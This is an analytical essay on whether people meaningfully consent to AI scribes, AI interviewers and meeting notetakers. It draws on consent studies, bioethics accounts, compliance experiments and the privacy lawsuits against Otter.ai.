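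Better consent forms improve understanding to a degree. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a study of a drug to prevent strokes. Each person read one of three forms, chosen at random, then answered 14 questions without looking back. The original form, which a drug company had used in a real trial, was 21 pages long, and its readers got 65.7% of the answers right. Readers of a 14-page version in plainer language got 79.3% right. Readers of a three-page version, based on a template from the US Food and Drug Administration, got 69.3% right, which was not significantly better than the original.

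The short form was as easy to read as the medium one, so its weakness was probably that it left things out. Its readers were also more likely to want more information about the study's procedures. Yet 95.2% of all participants felt well informed, including 93.2% of those who read the original and got a third of the questions wrong. The participants were not real patients, and timers on each page encouraged them to read everything, so people in actual trials may well do worse.

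How much people understand varies widely with the people and the test. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, participants in Romania scored an average of 6.81 out of 8 on a standard consent scenario. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 26.3% of participants in a nutrition survey in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia understood that the survey was research, and only 27% knew that they could withdraw.

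Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary medical care probably understand no more than trial participants do, because doctors are likely to explain less thoroughly than researchers. This suggests that a one-sentence explanation at the start of a visit may not be enough. But the important facts about a scribe are much simpler than randomisation. Most adults can follow "a company will keep a recording of this visit for 30 days," and patients who don't know this have usually not been told. The trial evidence is more relevant to the 57 NYU patients who agreed after the fuller account, because some of them may have skimmed or misunderstood it.

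### Whether consent requires understanding

If valid consent required people to understand everything researchers must tell them, a large share of medical research would be proceeding without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, point out that hardly anyone reacts as though this were happening. They describe a panel of experts who agreed on a list of facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of tissue and data for research. A third of potential donors did not understand the whole list, even after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were then unwilling to turn away people who had not understood them.

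Millum and Bromwich think the panel's second thoughts were right, and that what a person must be told is a separate matter from what she must understand. They compare two cases. In the first, a drug has a risk that nobody has discovered. A researcher tells a volunteer all the known risks, adds that there may be unknown ones, and the volunteer agrees. In the second, the researcher knows about the risk but doesn't mention it. The volunteer's consent seems valid in the first case and invalid in the second. Because he understands the same facts in both, the difference must come from the researcher's silence.

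On their view, disclosure mainly protects people from illegitimate control. Someone who withholds a relevant fact is steering the decision, even if the motive is kind, such as not wanting to worry a patient. The person asking for consent must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also explain it in a way he can follow.

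To consent, a person must understand only that someone is asking for their consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are agreeing to. A patient who says "yes" to a request to draw blood because he misheard it as a question about traffic has not consented to the blood draw.

This view can look too permissive. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who is about to join a study that would implant a device in his brain. He stares out of the window during the explanation, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He may know enough to give valid consent, but they agree that enrolling him would seem wrong. They attribute this to a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which gets stronger as the stakes rise. This seems a reasonable answer for Billy, and it implies that a doctor need not quiz every patient about an AI scribe.

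### How the accounts treat the 27 patients

If the 27 patients had heard only the brief explanation at a real visit and said yes, the philosophers' accounts would differ on whether each patient had consented, and on why.

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, the philosopher Tom Dougherty discusses a physician who does not tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient would have refused if he had known. The signed consent form doesn't justify the operation, because the patient signed it only because the physician failed to tell him. Dougherty concludes that consent is invalid when it results from a breach of a duty to disclose. If the missing fact would not have changed the patient's decision, the physician has been negligent, but the consent is still valid.

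The same sentence from a doctor about the scribe can therefore produce valid consent from some patients and invalid consent from others. Of the 84 patients who say yes, only the 57 or so who would have agreed anyway have consented. The doctor can't tell which patients those are, though if she knows the NYU figures, she knows that about one yes in three may be invalid.

This assumes that the doctor had a duty to mention the company and the storage, though clinics don't usually tell patients which firm hosts their medical records. The recording is different because patients expect a clinic to keep records, but few expect a recording of their own voice to leave the building. Dougherty limits the duty to what people can reasonably do, and allows that the time disclosure takes might limit it further. The Toronto doctor's two to five minutes do matter, but a clinic could save much of that time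 by sending the details ahead, and 43% of the UC Davis patients wanted to hear about the scribe when they made the appointment.

Dougherty is less concerned about patients who hear a proper explanation and ignore it. If someone chooses not to read a form of reasonable length, she is responsible for her own ignorance and her consent is still valid. This would apply to many of the 13 people at the English fracture clinic who said they would rather not know if the doctor was using AI, provided the information was available to them.

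Dougherty makes an exception for the most important facts. In one example, a medic finds a refugee trapped under rubble. Moving him carries a 50% risk of paralysis, and there are other options, but the two share no language. The refugee gives a thumbs-up to being moved. Dougherty thinks this is not valid consent, even though the medic has done everything possible to explain, because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternatives. A scribe rarely involves anything so serious, but it might for a few patients. One person in the NYU survey, worried about the political climate around women's health, would be "terrified" that someone could gather the information and use it against them.

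Millum and Bromwich would also reject the consent of the 27 if the doctor knew about the company, since the NYU survey gives strong reason to think the fact is relevant. A doctor who doesn't know where the audio goes is a harder case. She can't withhold what she doesn't know, so she hasn't illegitimately controlled the patient's choice. Millum and Bromwich say that a researcher who is ignorant of published risks fails a professional duty to keep up, but that this failure does not invalidate the volunteer's consent. Applied to scribes, this would make a patient's consent more secure when the doctor has not read the vendor's terms, which is hard to accept. A better approach is to count what the hospital knows, since it usually chose the product and signed the contract. Dougherty allows for this by letting an institution disclose the information.

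The 27 may also fail Millum and Bromwich's short test of understanding, because they may not have known what they were agreeing to. If a nurse asks to "draw blood" and then takes two pints, the patient has not agreed to that, because he reasonably took the words to mean a small sample. For the same reason, agreeing to "an AI to take notes" may not cover a company's keeping the audio. If a patient's permission is supposed to let the company have her words, the company's role is part of what she is agreeing to, and she has to understand it. She would not have to understand how the software turns speech into a note.

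Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), treat consent as successful communication between two people. On this view, the communication must be honest and intelligible but need not convey complete information. The brief explanation is certainly intelligible, but its honesty is harder to judge because a true statement can mislead by what it omits. A patient who hears that a tool "takes notes" may reasonably infer that nothing else happens to the conversation. Dougherty reads Manson and O'Neill as also requiring the patient to understand whatever the doctor must disclose. On that reading, the 27 would fail for the same reason as before.

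Gopal Sreenivasan is the most sceptical that consent requires much understanding. In a 2003 article in *The Lancet*, he argued that someone joining a trial needs to know only what consenting means and, in basic terms, what will happen to them, "injections, for example". But according to Dougherty, Sreenivasan still expects researchers to take reasonable steps to disclose the usual information, and denies only that volunteers have to absorb it. The clinic never took those steps with the 27, so his view gives the brief explanation little support. His argument also applies to trials in which independent reviewers have judged that the likely benefits to participants outweigh the risks. A doctor's choice of scribe does not normally get such a review, although a hospital could arrange one.

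Sreenivasan's view matters more for a patient who heard the fuller account, agreed and forgot most of it by the time she got home. He would count her consent as valid, and so would Dougherty and Millum and Bromwich in most cases. On Dougherty's reading of Manson and O'Neill, the validity of her consent would depend on how much she had understood when she agreed.

Ordinary people may be more lenient about what counts as consent than any of these philosophers. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers gave lay people stories in which someone agrees to something, such as surgery or a police search, because of a lie. Most said the deceived person had consented. They would presumably say the same of the 27, to whom nobody had lied.

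The philosophers could still be right, because people who say "she consented" may mean only that she said yes, and may still think the doctor treated her badly. But patients' own reports become hard to interpret. If a hospital asked the 27 afterwards whether they had consented to the scribe, nearly all of them might well say yes. The hospital would learn more by telling them about the company and asking whether they would agree again.

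## Whether people can in practice refuse

"Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked Lawrence and colleagues. The 27 NYU patients could refuse the scribe in the survey by choosing an answer in an app, but at a real visit, even after hearing everything about the scribe, they would have to turn down a doctor who is waiting to begin.

A person can refuse AI involvement in practice only if five conditions hold:

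- someone asks before the AI starts;
- an alternative exists;
- saying no costs little in time, care or goodwill;
- whoever hears the refusal acts on it;
- a person who has said yes can change their mind partway through.

A clinic can meet four of these and still leave a patient with no usable way to refuse.

### Where refusals fail

A doctor who mentions an AI scribe after switching it on has asked too late, because the software has already captured the patient's first words. Asking earlier may not help if the request is a sentence in the general form that patients sign to get any treatment. A patient may not see it, or may think that crossing it out puts the treatment in doubt. Lawrence and colleagues recommend keeping consent to a scribe separate from such forms for now.

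There is usually an alternative to an AI scribe, since the doctor can take notes by hand, but this may change as doctors lose the habit. In the hypothetical case of XY, the patient who gave in, the doctor said they now relied on the technology. One NYU patient wanted to know whether opting out was possible or whether the office now worked this way for everyone. Staying away from a technology is rarely a good alternative. Kane (2026) points out in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that people can protect their data by giving up smartphones, but only by losing touch with their communities. Similarly, Koko's users could avoid an AI-assisted message only by leaving it unread.

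Refusing often has real disadvantages, even when nobody intends them as a penalty. A patient who refuses an AI scribe may get less eye contact and less time because the doctor has to type. Doctors sometimes mention this when they ask for consent. In *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, Baum (2026), a urologist, suggests telling patients that a scribe lets the doctor spend more time listening and less time typing. That is fair to say if it is true, but the patient also learns that refusing will make the visit worse.

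A refusal can also be overlooked, as XY's was when the staff reopened a question that XY had already answered on the form. A clinic could make the same mistake without pressuring anyone if the form never reaches the doctor. A patient can see the doctor put the phone away, but when a hospital runs the software on its own servers, she has to take its word that her refusal had any effect.

Consent is hard to withdraw midway through a conversation that turns to a sensitive subject. A patient who agreed to the scribe for a sore knee may decide to mention her drinking. Asking the doctor to switch it off would reveal that she has something embarrassing to say, so she may prefer to say nothing. Switching it off also doesn't delete what it has already recorded. One NYU patient would have felt "violated" by a recording of private problems unless it was possible to filter or delete the conversation.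 Baum's suggested wording includes an offer to turn the scribe off at any time, but no offer to delete anything.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

Patients who say yes are unlikely to complain about any of this. Psychologists have found that people agree to requests they would much rather refuse, and that almost everyone underestimates how often this happens.

In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Yale Law Journal, 2019), Roseanna Sommers and the psychologist Vanessa Bohns studied how freely people agree to police searches, which US police may carry out without a warrant if the person agrees. In a laboratory, an experimenter asked participants to unlock their phones and hand them over so that she could look through them in another room. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, 97% of one group and 90% of another did so, with about 100 people in each. The researchers described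 the request to two further groups of about the same size, and 86% and 88% of them predicted that a reasonable person would refuse.

Sommers and Bohns then ran three more studies, and in one they asked to search people's bags instead of asking for their phones. Greco (2024), in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent*, reports that 94.6% of the people asked complied, while those who only imagined the request guessed on average that 43.8% would. Even people who had just faced the request guessed only 67.3%. In one study, the guesses were still far too low when the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy. Bohns said that two weeks passed before the first person refused to hand over a phone.

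Telling people that they may refuse did not make them feel any freer when Sommers and Bohns tried it, according to *Giving people the words to say no* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024). Other research has found that adding "but you are free to say no" to a request tends to increase compliance. Schlund and colleagues think such assurances address the fear of a penalty, when people are mainly afraid of being rude.

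They therefore tested whether it helps to give people the words for a refusal. An experimenter asked students for their unlocked phones and said either "If you'd like to refuse, you may do so" or "If you'd like to refuse, please say the words, 'I'd rather not.'" Both groups heard that refusing would not affect their payment or participation. Among 174 students, those given the words felt freer to say no, scoring 4.71 versus 4.25 on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment with 323 people and slightly longer scripts, the scores were 4.83 and 4.51.

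The effect on what people did was smaller and less certain. In the first experiment, 70% of those given words for refusing handed over their phones, against 80% of the others. In the second, it was 78% against 83%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined result fell just short of significance. A doctor who says "if you'd rather not, just say 'no scribe today'" probably makes refusing a little more comfortable but is unlikely to remove the pressure, since most people given the words still handed over their phones.

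### When refusing looks like distrust

People also find it hard to refuse when they know what the other person stands to gain. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) reports an experiment with passers-by in Pittsburgh. An adviser recommended one of two dice games with different prizes, and a stranger then chose which to play. Game A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. But some advisers got to play only if the stranger chose game B, so most of them recommended B.

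When the advisers did not disclose their interest in the worse game, 42% of the strangers chose it, compared with 76% when the researchers made the advisers disclose it in writing. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable turning the advice down. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, because ignoring what someone wants feels unkind once both people know about it.

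The pressure fell when people could choose without the adviser present. In a later experiment, 71% of strangers chose the worse game in front of an adviser who had disclosed his interest, but the share fell to 41% when they could change their minds in private after he left. In another group, who heard the disclosure but made their only choice in private, it was 42%. It also mattered who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser knew about the disclosure. When the adviser disclosed it in person, 77% chose the worse game. When the disclosure came in the written instructions, 60% did so if the adviser knew about it, and 43% if the strangers knew that he didn't.

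The same researchers later studied a different source of pressure in *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019). Once an adviser has admitted a conflict of interest, turning down the advice can look like an accusation of bias, and people follow it to avoid giving offence. On a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, a man in business dress offered passengers $5 for filling in a short survey, then let them swap the $5 for a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average. Without advice, 8% took the ticket. When he recommended it, 20% did, and when he also admitted that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. A warning that the lottery was risky produced no similar increase, so the extra conversation alone does not explain the result.

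The ferry study had 60 to 70 passengers per group, and the whole effect came from women, 47% of whom took the lottery after the disclosure, compared with 15% after the plain recommendation. Men's choices hardly differed between the two groups. The measured rise in fear of giving offence was only marginally significant, so the evidence that behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence that this fear explains the change.

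The researchers tested doctors' advice only in imagined scenarios. In one, 112 people listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a clinical trial, and some also heard that he would receive a fee for the referral. Those who heard about the fee worried more that if they refused, the doctor would think they considered him biased. But they were no more likely to say they would follow his advice, and in two larger scenario experiments, people told about a fee said they would be less likely to. The researchers suspect that people imagining a refusal underestimate how uncomfortable it would be, as people did in the phone experiments. Still, nobody has shown that disclosing a conflict of interest makes real patients more compliant.

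### From the laboratory to doctors and employers

Unlike a stranger who asks to look through someone's phone without giving a good reason, a doctor has a good reason to use a scribe, and most patients seem happy to agree. In the NYU survey, 77 of the 103 patients were comfortable or very comfortable with their physician using a scribe, although many of them had doubts about the data. So a patient's yes to a scribe is more likely to be sincere than a student's yes to a phone search. The experiments are relevant mainly to patients who would rather refuse, and suggest that many of them will agree anyway.

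Other differences make refusing a doctor harder. The experimenters in Schlund and colleagues' phone studies were undergraduates with no power over the participants, while patients need their doctor's goodwill, often for years. Schlund and colleagues note that power and status increase compliance, and that their script may not be enough for someone facing a more powerful person. A long relationship doesn't necessarily make refusing easier. *Insinuation Anxiety* cites research in which dental patients chose more expensive treatment the longer they had known their dentist.

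The conflict-of-interest experiments apply less directly, because doctors who use scribes are not usually steering patients towards something worse for them, and patients may benefit from the attention. But asking about a scribe often includes the two kinds of pressure that Sah and her colleagues describe: pressure to help the doctor and pressure not to seem distrustful. A doctor who says that the scribe spares her the typing tells the patient how she benefits. One NYU physician said his patients reply, "Anything to help you, Doc." They may simply be kind, but agreeing to help the doctor is different from wanting to be recorded. And a doctor who promises that the information is "private and protected", as Baum suggests, makes it harder to refuse without seeming to doubt her.

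People who design consent procedures are in much the same position as those who guessed at other people's behaviour in the phone studies. A hospital manager who writes "patients may decline at any time" has to imagine what refusing would be like. Patients may also misjudge themselves. At the English fracture clinic, Kathiramalai and colleagues asked 54 patients whether a clinician's recommendation would affect their consent to an AI scribe. Twenty-nine expected it to make no difference, 19 said they would be more likely to agree, and six less likely. The 29 may have been too confident, because they answered in a waiting room where nobody was asking them to agree to anything.

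A request from an employer is probably the hardest to refuse, though none of these experiments tested one. A manager who asks to use an AI notetaker in a performance review also helps decide the employee's pay. The employee may lose something by refusing, even if the manager never says so, and can't easily find out beforehand. Sometimes the employer doesn't offer a choice, and then it is hard to call the employee's compliance consent. In the early 2000s, for example, Verizon New England required employees to use company phones that tracked their location on and off company property, according to a 2025 paper in OBHDP, a journal of organisational behaviour.

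### Job applicants who could choose a human

The evidence so far comes from situations in which refusing meant disappointing someone. In a large hiring experiment, by contrast, some people could avoid the AI by picking another option. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. One group of applicants had an interview with a human recruiter, another had one with an AI voice agent, and a third could choose between the two. Human recruiters judged all the interviews and made every hiring decision.

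In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 53,660 of a company's 67,056 eligible applications to a human or an AI interviewer. The other applicants, about 13,400, could choose, and 78% chose the AI and 22% the human. Among applicants assigned to the AI, about 5% ended the interview early because they did not want to talk to it.

The 78% is good evidence that many people accept AI involvement willingly. Applicants could get a human interviewer without rejecting anyone, so politeness can't explain much of the result. They may also have had reasons to prefer the AI, since those who spoke to it were half as likely as the others to report gender discrimination by the interviewer.

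Because the assignment was random, about 22% of the applicants who had to talk to the AI would presumably have picked a human if they could. Only about 5% left the interview, so perhaps three in four of those who would have preferred a human went ahead with the AI. Some of them may have had only a slight preference, and leaving an interview could lose them a job, a much greater risk than ticking a box. But a firm that offered no choice and counted only the people who left would have greatly underestimated how many preferred a human.

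Some applicants who chose a human may have hurt their chances of a job offer, since applicants assigned to the AI were 12% more likely to receive one than those assigned to a human. They could not have known this, and most recruiters had predicted the opposite. Fair alternatives are therefore harder to provide than they look, because the organisation may not know which option is better.

If an organisation can't offer a human at the start, a human review afterwards may help somewhat. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants reacted better to a company if a manager reviewed the AI's decision to reject them. Such a review gives people a way to contest the outcome, but it doesn't let them avoid the AI.

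### Whether awkwardness undermines consent

Someone could accept all these findings and still deny that they matter for consent, because awkwardness is not coercion. People agree to help friends move house partly because refusing would be embarrassing, and nobody thinks the friends have wronged them. A hard choice can also be voluntary. A patient with a gangrenous leg may hate both options, but if she agrees to the amputation, the surgeon has her permission. On this view, a patient who accepts an AI scribe because refusing is uncomfortable has made an ordinary decision, and treating her as a victim is condescending.

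In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that consent could justify a police search even if the person did not know they could refuse. Courts look for clear signs of coercion, such as a demand in place of a question, or a drawn weapon. Sommers and Bohns argue that this misunderstands how people behave, because a polite request is often enough to make them comply, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*.

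That objection is right about behaviour, but it doesn't settle what consent requires. Bohns herself said of the people who handed over their phones, "They are free to say no, but they aren't exercising that right." In Behavioral Scientist's *How Psychology Could Change the Way We Understand Consent*, she distinguishes legally consenting from feeling that one has consented. She thinks psychologists should study the feeling, which affects people's trust and sense of respect even when their consent is legally valid. One can agree with her and still hold that most people in the phone experiments consented.

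The disagreement is about what voluntariness protects. If it protects people only from threats, hardly any of the pressure described here makes their consent involuntary. If it also protects their ability to act on what they want, then a request that nine in ten people grant, many against their own preference, is a poor way to find out who is willing. Faden and Beauchamp's condition of substantial freedom from control by others falls between these views, since it can rule out some pressure that is not a threat without ruling out all embarrassment.

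The surgeon can't remove the difficulty of the amputation patient's choice, because it comes from the gangrene. But the doctor who asks about a scribe creates much of the difficulty herself by asking face to face at the start of the visit, and she or the clinic could easily remove a good deal of it. So a patient's reluctant yes may well be valid while the clinic is still at fault for the way it asked. In Millum and Bromwich's similar case, Billy might give valid consent to a brain implant even though the researchers ought to do more before enrolling him.

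How much pressure is acceptable also depends on who is asking and for what. EFF wants to ban consent searches of phones during traffic stops, where drivers do not feel free to leave, but would allow them under strict limits in calmer settings. A similar sliding scale makes sense for AI. A patient's slight embarrassment about refusing an AI scribe is a small matter when she has a sprained ankle, but more serious when she has come to discuss an abusive partner. XY's consent seems doubtful even by a lenient standard, because XY had already refused and agreed only when staff pressed. An employee who agrees because she expects to be punished for refusing is closer to being threatened than embarrassed.

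### Asking in two steps

Lawrence and colleagues propose asking patients about scribes in two steps. Before the visit, the clinic explains what the scribe does, who the vendor is and how the data are handled, either through the online portal or at the front desk. The clinician then confirms the patient's agreement in the room, immediately before starting the scribe. The scribe stays off unless the patient says yes, and patients can withdraw later. The researchers based the proposal on interviews and surveys and did not test it.

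The first step gives patients time to think without the doctor watching. One NYU patient wanted the front desk to ask, so that patients wouldn't feel pressured into saying yes. In the Pittsburgh experiments, people felt less pressure when they could decide in private or when someone other than the adviser gave them the information. The second step catches patients who never saw the message and lets patients know when the recording begins. One physician preferred to ask while pressing the record button, because asking at any other time felt "sneaky".

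Whether the remedy works depends on where the patient gives her answer. If the portal only provides information, she still has to refuse the doctor in person. It would be better if she could record a no on the portal and the doctor saw it before the visit. She should be able to change a yes to a no during the visit, but the doctor should not reopen a no. XY also had both a form and a conversation, and the staff used the conversation to undo the form. Under this rule, someone who refused because of a misunderstanding may miss a benefit. The clinic can reduce that risk by telling patients that they are welcome to raise the subject themselves.

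Clinicians object mainly to the time consent takes. One NYU physician, counting every second of a visit, called "a consent plus an explanation" a waste of time. Another thought clerks should obtain consent. An explanation as long as the Toronto doctor's could use up much of the time the scribe is supposed to save. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, a two-minute explanation to each would take 40 minutes, while a 20-second confirmation would take about seven. Most of that saving comes from moving the explanation to the portal or the front desk, where somebody still has to write it, keep it accurate and answer questions.

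Moving the explanation creates other problems. One physician pointed out that some people agree to forms without reading them, while others miss the form and lose the benefits of the scribe. Patients who don't use the portal, or don't read English well, would depend on the front desk. Many patients also want to be asked more than once. At the fracture clinic, 24 of 54 wanted to give consent every time a clinician used the AI, 12 wanted to give it at every visit, and six wanted to agree once for all future visits. The remaining 12 preferred that clinicians not use it at all. A brief confirmation at each visit would satisfy most of those who want to be asked again, but clinicians would have to keep asking long after it began to feel like a formality.

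Lawrence and colleagues also suggest letting patients agree in part, for example to a scribe at routine visits but not at mental health assessments. This would help the patient with the sore knee if the clinic let her say in advance which subjects the scribe should be turned off for, so that she wouldn't have to announce anything on the day. But the doctor would have to notice the change of subject and turn off the scribe on the phone, which adds a task to a visit the scribe was meant to make easier.

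## When several people share the conversation

A patient who agrees with her doctor on which subjects an AI scribe may record consents only for herself. Suppose her daughter comes to the visit and mentions her own depression while they go over the family's medical history. The microphone picks up the daughter too, but nobody has asked for her consent.

People can waive only their own claims, so a patient can let an AI scribe record her own words but not her daughter's. Asking the daughter too would take a few seconds. If the daughter says no and her mother says yes, the doctor can switch the scribe off while the daughter speaks. The mother's wishes should probably decide the rest, since the note is about her care. The daughter will have little control over the recording afterwards. A Washington judge held, according to the AMA, that patients have no right to a scribe's audio, and a relative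 presumably has no better claim.

Some of the people an AI recorder picks up don't know it is there. These recorders now come as tie clips, credit cards and smart glasses, according to Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026), and someone wearing one in a café may record the next table. Dozens of consumers are suing Meta over its AI glasses and have added claims on behalf of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded, according to Law360's *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*. The wearer's agreement with Meta can't cover bystanders, who have no chance to refuse.

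### One objector in a six-person meeting

Everyone in a meeting can be asked for consent, but the group still needs a rule for when people disagree. It could let anyone veto the recording, leave the decision to the host, or let each person decide only about their own words.

Suppose six people meet to plan a project, and the host, Tom, wants to use an AI notetaker. Ines objects. Her part of the work is late because she has been having medical treatment, and she expects the delay to come up. Karim is still learning the language and follows the conversation better with a live transcript.

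If anyone can veto the recording, Ines can explain the delay freely. The other five lose the automatic notes, so one of them has to write minutes and will take less part in the discussion. For Karim, losing the notes is more than an inconvenience. Vetoes would also be common in larger groups. If one person in ten objected to notetakers, independently of the others, all six would agree only 53% of the time (0.9^6), and everyone in a meeting of twenty would agree about 12% of the time.

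Actual vetoes would probably be much rarer, because Ines has to deny five colleagues something they want, and people find it hard to refuse even one stranger. Tom could reduce the pressure by asking everyone privately beforehand and, if anyone objects, announcing only that the meeting will go ahead without the notetaker.

A veto can also protect people who don't deserve it. Clifford Chance describes how Marathon Engineering dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in a remote meeting in February 2025. After she left the call, the discussion continued, and the notetaker, Fireflies.ai, kept recording and then sent her the transcript. In it, someone hoped that a replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. If her colleagues had been able to veto the recording, she might never have learned of the remark.

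If Tom decides, the other five get their notes and Karim gets his transcript. Ines can talk about her treatment on the record, give a vague excuse, or leave. If she gives a vague excuse, the others have to plan around a delay they don't understand. *Jarvis* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that listens and speaks in Zoom meetings, adopts a version of this rule. The agent appears in the list of participants, and joining the meeting counts as consent. The agent can also raise a hand and wait for the group to let it speak. That gives the group control over its interruptions, but anyone who doesn't want it to listen still has to stay away.

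Most people may not mind the host deciding to record a meeting, as long as the recording is tightly limited. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated minutes in automotive engineering, asked 41 people whether they would agree to have meetings recorded for this purpose. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the average answer was 1.59, and at least half gave a plain yes. But they were told that the recording would be deleted after processing and used for nothing else, and many commercial products come with no such promise. The most common reason against recording, given by 12 people, was the protection of personal or confidential information. Four people thought recording would inhibit open discussion.

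If each person controls only their own words, the notetaker leaves out whatever Ines says. This looks like the fairest compromise, because Karim still gets most of his transcript and Ines doesn't have to stop anyone else from using the tool. But the notes will have gaps, which may mislead a reader who learns that the group moved a deadline but not why. The rule protects Ines only if the rest of the transcript doesn't reveal what she said.

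### Why removing one voice may not protect the speaker

Other people's replies can reveal Ines's private information. If Tom answers, "I'm sorry about the surgery, take until June," the transcript contains her news even though it includes none of her words.

A language model may also be able to fill in what is missing. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) deals with AI assistants, such as those in smart glasses or earbuds, that hear only their user to protect the other person's privacy. The researchers had language models recreate the other person's turns from the user's side of the conversation. The results were inexact, and often several versions were plausible. This doesn't prove that someone could recover Ines's exact words, but the gist might be enough to embarrass her. A wrong guess could be worse, because it would attribute to her something she never said.

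Editing out names has similar problems. *AegisVox* (2026) tested software that replaces identifying details in recorded speech. In one recording, the software correctly changed "Doris" to "Nina", but the next sentence still began "So Doris". The paper warns that a good score on a single edited passage doesn't prove that every identifier has been removed from the whole conversation.

The software also has to identify which voice to leave out. On a video call each person usually has a separate audio stream, so a notetaker could drop Ines's before transcribing anything. In a shared room, like the one the patient and her daughter are in, it has to pick one person's voice out of a single recording, which *Jarvis* describes as a much harder problem.

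A better compromise is to let anyone pause the whole recording. If the discussion of Ines's delay takes ten minutes, the others lose a sixth of their notes, and neither her words nor the replies are recorded. Read.ai already allows something close to this. It lets any participant stop a recording, including people who don't use the service, according to *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), a complaint against one of its rivals. Ines would still have to speak up in front of her colleagues, but she would be asking them to give up much less.

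### One-party and all-party consent

US recording laws roughly follow two of these rules. Under federal law and in most states, including New York and Texas, one participant's consent is enough, so any of the six could record the meeting, whatever Tom or Ines wanted. Other states require everyone's consent, which gives each participant a veto. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* (2026) lists California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington as states that require it. Neither kind of law gives people control over only their own words.

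Online meetings often cross state lines. Many states apply the law of the place where the recording happens, but California has applied its rule to recordings made elsewhere that disadvantage Californians. If Ines is in California and the other five are in Texas, the safe course is to ask everyone. Two practising lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government suggest a roll call, with procedures for people who join late, object or change their minds. The others' agreement does not cover someone who joins late.

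One-party consent does not apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). Lawyers are now using this exception against companies that train AI on what their notetakers record.

### The suit against Otter.ai

Otter.ai sells a notetaker that joins Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams calls as a participant. Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, was on a Zoom call in February 2025 when someone else's Otter notetaker transcribed it. He sued in federal court that August. According to his complaint, the notetaker asks only the host for permission, and if the host has linked an Otter account to the meeting software, it may join without asking anyone. Only the host can switch it off, and the setting that warns participants in advance is off by default. Brewer also alleges that Otter trains its AI on the conversations.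 In its privacy policy, Otter tells account holders to make sure they have the necessary permissions from others. Brewer's lawyers say this outsources Otter's legal obligations to its customers.

Brewer is what Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, call a secondary stakeholder, someone who influences an AI system without having a contract with it. They argue that such people can't consent until somebody informs them. Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter, rather than the account holder, would keep what he said.

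The court combined his case with three similar ones. In March 2026 the plaintiffs argued that Otter had recorded job interviews and medical consultations even after participants tried to disable the notetaker, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs defend US privacy claims against Otter.ai* (2026). Otter replied that it can't be an eavesdropper because it only provides a service to the account holder or host.

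On 13 August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims against Otter proceed under the federal wiretap law, California's privacy law and Illinois's law on biometric data such as voiceprints. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower ones but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that she decided only that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter was a third-party eavesdropper. Clifford Chance overstates the ruling by describing it as a holding that Otter was one, since whether Otter broke the law remains undecided.

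Her reasoning depended on what Otter allegedly does with the conversations. If Otter keeps them to develop its own products, it looks more like an extra party than like the host's tape recorder. A company whose notetaker worked only for the host and then deleted everything would have a much better defence, at least in some courts. Holland & Knight (2026) note that early rulings on generative AI and privacy have been mixed. Many of the NYU patients made a similar distinction between the scribe and its vendor.

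To show that a conversation was private, people who sue a company for listening to it must reveal something about it. In one case, according to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, a consultant's column, calling a meeting "sensitive" was not enough for the judge. The invasion-of-privacy claim survived only for someone who described a call with a medical provider.

In July 2026 plaintiffs also sued Granola, whose notetaker captures sound directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears on the call. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report the allegation that Granola markets this invisibility as a feature. On some plans it also allegedly uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out, and people without accounts can't opt out. In a case about Google's AI features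 in Gmail, Chat and Meet, by contrast, the court found that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an order against Google because they could switch the features off themselves. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026, and the plaintiffs have since amended it.

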